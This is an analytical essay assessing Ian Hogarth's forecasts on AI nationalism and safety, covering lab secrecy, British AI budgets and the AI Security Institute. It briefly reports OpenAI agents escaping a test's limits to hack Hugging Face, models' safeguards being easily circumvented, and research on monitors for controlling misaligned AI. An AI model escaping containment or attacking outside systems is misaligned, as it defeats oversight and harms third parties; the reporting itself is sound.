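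Commercial secrecy soon became at least as important. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In November 2026 the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Such redactions can be made for safety, since faster rivals may be less careful, but they also protect a company's lead.

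By contrast, Moonshot and other Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights, and DeepSeek has published fairly detailed accounts of its training methods. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry.

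Secrecy at American laboratories therefore delays malicious users by months rather than shutting them out. Hogarth's claim is partly borne out. Key research did disappear from public view, but his reason explains only part of it, and he did not foresee that China would supply the main alternative.

### AI among government priorities

AI has not become the most important area of government policy, at least as measured by budgets. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the British Budget of October 2026 included more than £700 million for AI. The British state spends more than £1.3 trillion a year, so this would be about 0.05% of annual spending even if ministers spent it all in one year. More than half was for security, including £165 million to guard against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

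The same Budget took money from other departments for defence. Ministers had already cut departments' capital budgets by 1% to save £4 billion, and now cut them by another 1% to raise £3 billion (Coe, 2026, *The Budget*). Part of this came from the former science and technology department. Together, the cuts for defence are worth more than the £4.3 billion of AI commitments above, so Britain favoured conventional defence when it had to choose.

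Political attention has grown faster than budgets. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, called AI "the defining currency of economic and hard power" when she launched the hardware plan. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI in the November 2026 US midterms, and the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

But those candidates talked mainly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The claim has failed on money and on votes. It may yet come true for legislators' time, but largely because of domestic worries, whereas Hogarth had expected rivalry with other countries to be a large part of the reason.

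### Whether rivalry sped up AI

Progress has accelerated. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, something that can happen without competition between states.

The timing of investment does little to show whether commercial or national competition drove it. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $150 billion in 2023, little changed from the year before, and reached about $410 billion in 2025. That looks more like a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, than to the national AI strategies of 2017 and 2018. But the first American chip controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, so both kinds of competition intensified at about the same time. Companies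 also cite China when they ask for permits and lighter regulation, but commercial competition alone would give them reason to do so.

Rivalry can also slow progress. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same US chip curbs give Chinese companies a reason to train models more efficiently and develop their own chips, which could speed up progress later. The claim about speed can't be tested, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without these pressures.

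## How Hogarth moved from forecasting the race to trying to slow it

In 2018 Hogarth predicted that states would race each other to develop AI. Five years later he asked governments to slow the race between AI companies, and within two months he had a government post in which he could try to slow it.

### Forecasts with a deadline

Two weeks after *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, another investor in London, published the first State of AI Report, an annual survey of AI research, talent, industry and politics. Unlike the essay, it set a time limit. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) made eight forecasts for the following 12 months:

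| Forecast | What had happened by mid-2019 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory makes a significant research breakthrough | Researchers at Tencent and a Hong Kong university trained an image-recognition network in four minutes |
| DeepMind makes a breakthrough in the computer game StarCraft | Its program AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0 |
| Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, stays dominant | It did |
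| A drug discovered with machine learning succeeds in trials | None had |
| American and Chinese technology companies buy more than $5 billion of European machine learning companies | They did not |
| The government of an OECD country blocks an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company | None had |
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Washington had restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, but not yet its supplies from Taiwan |
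| A major research institution stops publishing openly for geopolitical reasons | OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, but for fear of misuse |

The State of AI Report website lists three hits, one partial hit and four misses for that year. The hits are presumably the first three forecasts, which were all about research. If so, the forecasts closest to AI nationalism, on takeovers, chips and secrecy, included no full hits and at most one partial hit.

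The chip forecast came true, but late. In May 2020 the United States required foreign factories to get a licence before using American technology to make Huawei's chips, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. The forecast of a blocked takeover is harder to defend, even eight years later. China's reversal of the Manus sale would not count, because China does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and Nvidia gave up on Arm before any government prohibited the deal. Hogarth's geopolitical forecasts with deadlines mostly missed, which is a reason not to give too much credit to the essay, whose predictions had no deadlines.

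Later editions did somewhat better. The website's tally for the reports from 2018 to 2024 is 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Hogarth shares responsibility only for the editions up to October 2022, when the last one he co-wrote came out. Since then, Benaich has produced the report with his investment firm, Air Street Capital.

Hogarth's attention was meanwhile shifting towards safety. In *The geopolitics of AI*, a podcast interview, Clifford (2021) asked him how countries could avoid a dangerous race to the bottom. For that year's State of AI Report, Hogarth and Benaich counted fewer than 100 people working on alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at the main laboratories trying to build AGI. Alignment researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. The count depends on who qualifies as an alignment researcher, but even twice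 as many would have been few.

### The case against "God-like AI"

In April 2023 the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. It opens with a dinner in London that February, where an AI researcher told Hogarth that AGI was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home thinking about his four-year-old son, and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. He included himself in the criticism, since he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups.

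Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns on its own and can transform the world around it. He began his argument with the compute used to train the largest models, which had grown 100 million-fold in ten years. The models' abilities sometimes jumped sharply as they grew, and developers could not reliably predict what a larger model would do because they do not write the rules it follows. Alignment research had not solved this problem, and Hogarth thought it had mostly taught developers to hide bad behaviour from users. Investors made the problem worse by rewarding more capable systems, and he had found it hard to persuade them to fund alignment at all.

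Hogarth also returned to the Manhattan Project, which he had used in 2018 to show how much states might one day spend on AI. Now he pointed out that before the first test in 1945, the project's physicists had checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and had shown this to be almost impossible. AI developers had no theory good enough for a similar calculation.

His main proposal was a thought experiment called "the Island". Experts would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell such a system until it was "provably safe". Narrower AI tools would go through something like the approval process for new drugs. Hogarth cited Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out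 of dangerous research.

Hogarth did not explain who would decide that a system was safe, or how to enforce the ban on a country that refused to join. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the Island requires the leading states to give up an advantage together, and Hogarth had argued in 2018 that states would put their own citizens ahead of internationalist aims. A milder version has since found support in Britain. In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

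Hogarth disclosed that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He credited the company with having 42% of its team on alignment in 2021, but thought it was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. He said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race and that he would support a plan to turn the existing ones into something like Cern.

Critics thought such fears were a distraction. When an open letter signed by Hogarth called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded that talk of dangerously powerful AI was "hype" that helps companies attract money. It wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Hogarth reported this objection in his essay and replied that governments could deal with present and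 future harms at the same time.

The charge of hype has become harder to sustain since July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A parliamentary committee raised the incident with ministers in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The charge of distraction has held up better, because the British institute that Hogarth went on to chair dropped from its work some of the present harms that worried its critics.

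### What the 2023 essay got wrong

Hogarth predicted that models trained in 2024 would use "as much as 100 times the compute" of the largest models of April 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released a month before the essay, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, so a hundredfold increase would be 2 × 10^27. Meta disclosed 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest model of 2024. The biggest training run under way that year was probably for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch estimates took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 calculations, a little over 20 times as many as GPT-4.

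The words "as much as" make the forecast an upper limit, but the real increase was still far below it. Hogarth may have started from too low a base, since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret and his essay gave 10^24 for the largest model of 2022. He urged governments to take control during 2023 by regulating access to the most advanced hardware. But Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that used less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so limits on hardware alone might have slowed progress less than he expected.

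He was closer on China, where he thought sanctions on advanced chips made it unlikely that companies would race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. None has, but the sanctions have not kept them far behind. In cybersecurity tests, the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

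Hogarth also doubted that the Communist Party would let a company build an AGI more powerful than Xi Jinping. Beijing has not stopped DeepSeek, which openly aims to build AGI, although nobody knows what the government would do if the company came close. Hogarth's case for slowing down depended on a nationalist policy, because Western companies could safely pause only if chip sanctions held China back.

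His gloomiest forecast was that it would probably take "a major misuse event — a catastrophe" to wake up governments and the public. Britain announced an AI taskforce less than two weeks after the essay appeared, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, both without a catastrophe. Neither step slowed the race, though, so a stronger version of the forecast, that slowing the race would take a catastrophe, could still come true. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*).

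### The Taskforce and the Institute

The British government gave its new Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. Ministers wanted the Taskforce to build "sovereign" capability in these models and promote their safe use, which was close to the "AI Patriotism" Hogarth had recommended for Britain in 2018. By the time ministers named him chair in June, they were putting safety research first.

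The budget made this a sensible choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the Taskforce could have paid for roughly one such model. The same money could hire many people to test other developers' models.

Hogarth reported on the work as a founder might report to investors. In the first progress report, in September 2023, he wrote that the department had only one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI when he arrived. The Taskforce, now renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, had recruited people with a combined 50 years of such experience, and the total reached 150 years by the end of October. These figures measured hiring, and the first substantial findings came in May 2024, when the team had more than 30 technical researchers. It had tested five unnamed models and found that people could get around the safeguards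 of all five with basic techniques.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on how people could use AI for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said the Institute had focused on security from the start. This was mostly true of its tests, although its earlier research had also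 covered AI's wider effects on society. The next interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* suggested the appointment would strengthen ties with the intelligence services.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. It also had more than £15 million for research grants and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. Its test results were becoming more alarming. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network the Institute had built. By December two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, though with safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

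In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's departing chief scientist, describes its influence favourably. When the Institute began studying "control", meaning ways to contain an AI system that may have the wrong goals, no developer had such defences, so its researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving does not claim that the Institute caused the change, and he still thinks technical safety research is moving too slowly.

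On 30 November 2026 the Institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hogarth had made much the same argument in the Financial Times three and a half years before it became the British government's official advice.

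### Hogarth's investments and his post

Hogarth's shares in AI companies created an obvious conflict of interest with his job overseeing the testing of their products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) describes how the government dealt with this. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in Conjecture and Lakera, two smaller companies whose work overlapped with the Taskforce's. He also sold his stake in the British AI company Faculty, although the rules did not require it, and arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators.

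Hogarth sold the shares at their June 2023 value, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. This probably cost him a lot of money, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in May 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026.

The arrangement was looser for Plural, the venture capital firm Hogarth co-founded in 2021. He could remain a partner as long as he stayed out of its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope and shared no confidential information. He also had to withdraw from government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

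In November 2026 Plural closed a €1 billion fund, and Technopolis News' *Plural raises $1.1B for Europe's next moonshots* (2026) still listed Hogarth among the firm's six partners. *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund* (Butcher, 2026) gives the fund's themes as defence, energy and AI infrastructure. Plural has backed the military AI company Helsing, in which Hogarth had also invested personally, and Olix, one of the chip start-ups that ministers hope will supply Britain's next supercomputer. The Institute does not buy those chips, but Plural stands to gain if the government's plan for British hardware succeeds.

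Hogarth has therefore not abandoned the patriotic half of his 2018 programme. Another Plural partner, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, told Butcher that each euro a government commits to a company like Helsing can attract several times as much private money. That resembles the fifth policy on Hogarth's 2018 list, in which the state becomes a major customer. Since 2024, Hogarth has spoken publicly more about the Institute's work than about sovereignty, so his investments are the better guide to his views on sovereignty.

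It is unclear whether Hogarth still chairs the Institute. The government's register gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his term, but the Institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who helped set up the Institute, has since become director, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment but did not name the chair.

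### Testing by permission

In his Financial Times essay, Hogarth wanted politicians to question AI leaders under oath and demand complete records of the security problems they had found. As chair he had no such powers, because the Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Several companies had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not yet done so.

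The Institute's access to models then improved. In November and December 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 the Institute listed early access to leading models among its main strengths. But companies grant this access voluntarily and can limit or withdraw it, which gives the Institute a reason to stay on good terms with them.

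Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Her letter to the government also criticised Clifford, Hogarth's podcast host, for staying on as chair of a public research agency after taking a senior role at Anthropic. The following month *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the Institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

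### Cooperation between states

Hogarth had called for international cooperation and research on AI's risks at the end of his 2018 essay, so neither idea was new in 2023. But in 2018 he expected a nationalist phase before the world came to treat AI as a global public good. By 2023 he thought it was too dangerous for governments to wait.

Cooperation began during the nationalist phase, so events have not followed either timetable. The Bletchley summit brought the United States and China together a year after the first American chip controls. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Irving helped word the pledge. That November, nine governments and the EU's AI office met as a network of safety institutes, but China was not a member.

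The effort then weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China and about 60 others supported. Four months later the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and in July China proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Some leaders also used the comparison with CERN for other purposes. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI gigafactories to "a CERN for AI", although they are meant to strengthen European industry rather than contain dangerous research.

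Britain is now trying again. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles: people must be able to control AI systems, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the public must benefit. The Institute is to draft standards for the other countries to discuss. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

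So far governments have agreed to share research, compare tests and make statements. None has given an international body control over a leading model or the power to stop its development, and the compact as proposed would not either. The closest thing to a global public good is the Chinese models that anyone can download, but private companies decide whether to release them and Beijing could restrict them. The nationalist phase in Hogarth's ninth claim has arrived, but the claim as a whole remains untestable because he gave no date for what would follow.
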